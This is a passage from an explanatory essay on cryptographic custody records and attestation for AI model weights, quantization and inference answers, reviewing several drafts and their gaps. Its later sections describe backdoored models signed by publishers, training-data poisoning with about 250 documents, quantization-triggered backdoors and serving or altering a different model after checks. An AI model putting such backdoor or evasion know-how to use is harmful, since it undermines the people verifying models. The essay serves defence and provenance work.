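*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain with five kinds of signed record, covering the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment on a server and each answer the model gives. Every record after the first refers to an earlier one, usually by its hash. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft from March 2026, and a second version followed in August. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has the related aim of creating records of a model's development that nobody can alter unnoticed.

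Sharif's quantization record contains hashes of the original file, the quantized file and the conversion program. It also gives the amount by which the numbers in each layer changed, and a verifier should reject a file if the errors are too large. As Liu and Tsai point out, the draft doesn't require the calibration file, and a hash of the program identifies it but doesn't help anyone build an equivalent on another machine. An error limit would also miss a change like their edit to a single word.

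One advantage of the error check is that a verifier in 2126 would need only the two files and a description of their formats, and wouldn't have to run any software from 2026. The check could still expose crude tampering as a supplement to the rebuilders' statements.

However, the March version isn't designed to last. It signs everything with P-256 and leaves post-quantum signatures to a later revision. It mentions outside timestamps as a remedy for false dates, but its records have no place for them, and it doesn't cover renewal. The keys that sign answers should change at least monthly. The draft recommends that providers keep each old key online for 30 days and then move it to their own archives. After that, checking an old answer depends on the provider, unless somebody else saved the key.

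The first link is also weaker than the others. The training record proves that the publisher signed a particular list of documents. A verifier can't confirm that the publisher trained the model on those documents and no others, because that would mean training it again.

### What an intact record leaves unproved

A perfect custody record shows that today's weights are the ones the publisher signed in 2026, or were derived from those through known steps, but it can't show that the publisher was honest. A company can train a model with a hidden behaviour and sign it properly, and archives can then preserve it faithfully for a century.

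An honest publisher may also sign weights that somebody has already tampered with. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. If such sabotage happens before signing, the signature covers the sabotaged version. Sharif cites research suggesting that about 250 poisoned training documents can compromise a model of any size.

Attackers can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized. Every signature in the custody record would then be genuine, and every rebuilder would report a match, because the conversion was faithful. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7% for one such attack. Liu and Tsai ran published attack code on a small model and didn't get it to work, so the attack may be harder in practice than that figure suggests. A custodian who stores a quantized copy should still test how that copy behaves, since tests of the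 original may not apply to it.

The record also doesn't show which model a company's service is running. The company could keep the signed weights in its archive and serve a smaller model to save money. Spoczynski and Melara point out that even if the company loads the right files, an attacker could alter them in memory after the check but before the GPU uses them. Sharif's signed answers include the model's hash, but a provider that controls the key can sign the output of a different model.

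Stronger evidence has to come from the hardware. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another Internet-Draft, defines a signed receipt for a single answer that links the model's identity, hashes of the question and answer, and information about the protected hardware that ran the model. Tsyrulnikov stresses that a receipt is only evidence, because the verifier still has to judge the hardware's attestation. That attestation normally depends on a key in the chip and a certificate from its manufacturer, so a receipt that somebody may need in 2060 has to be timestamped and renewed, just as the weights do.
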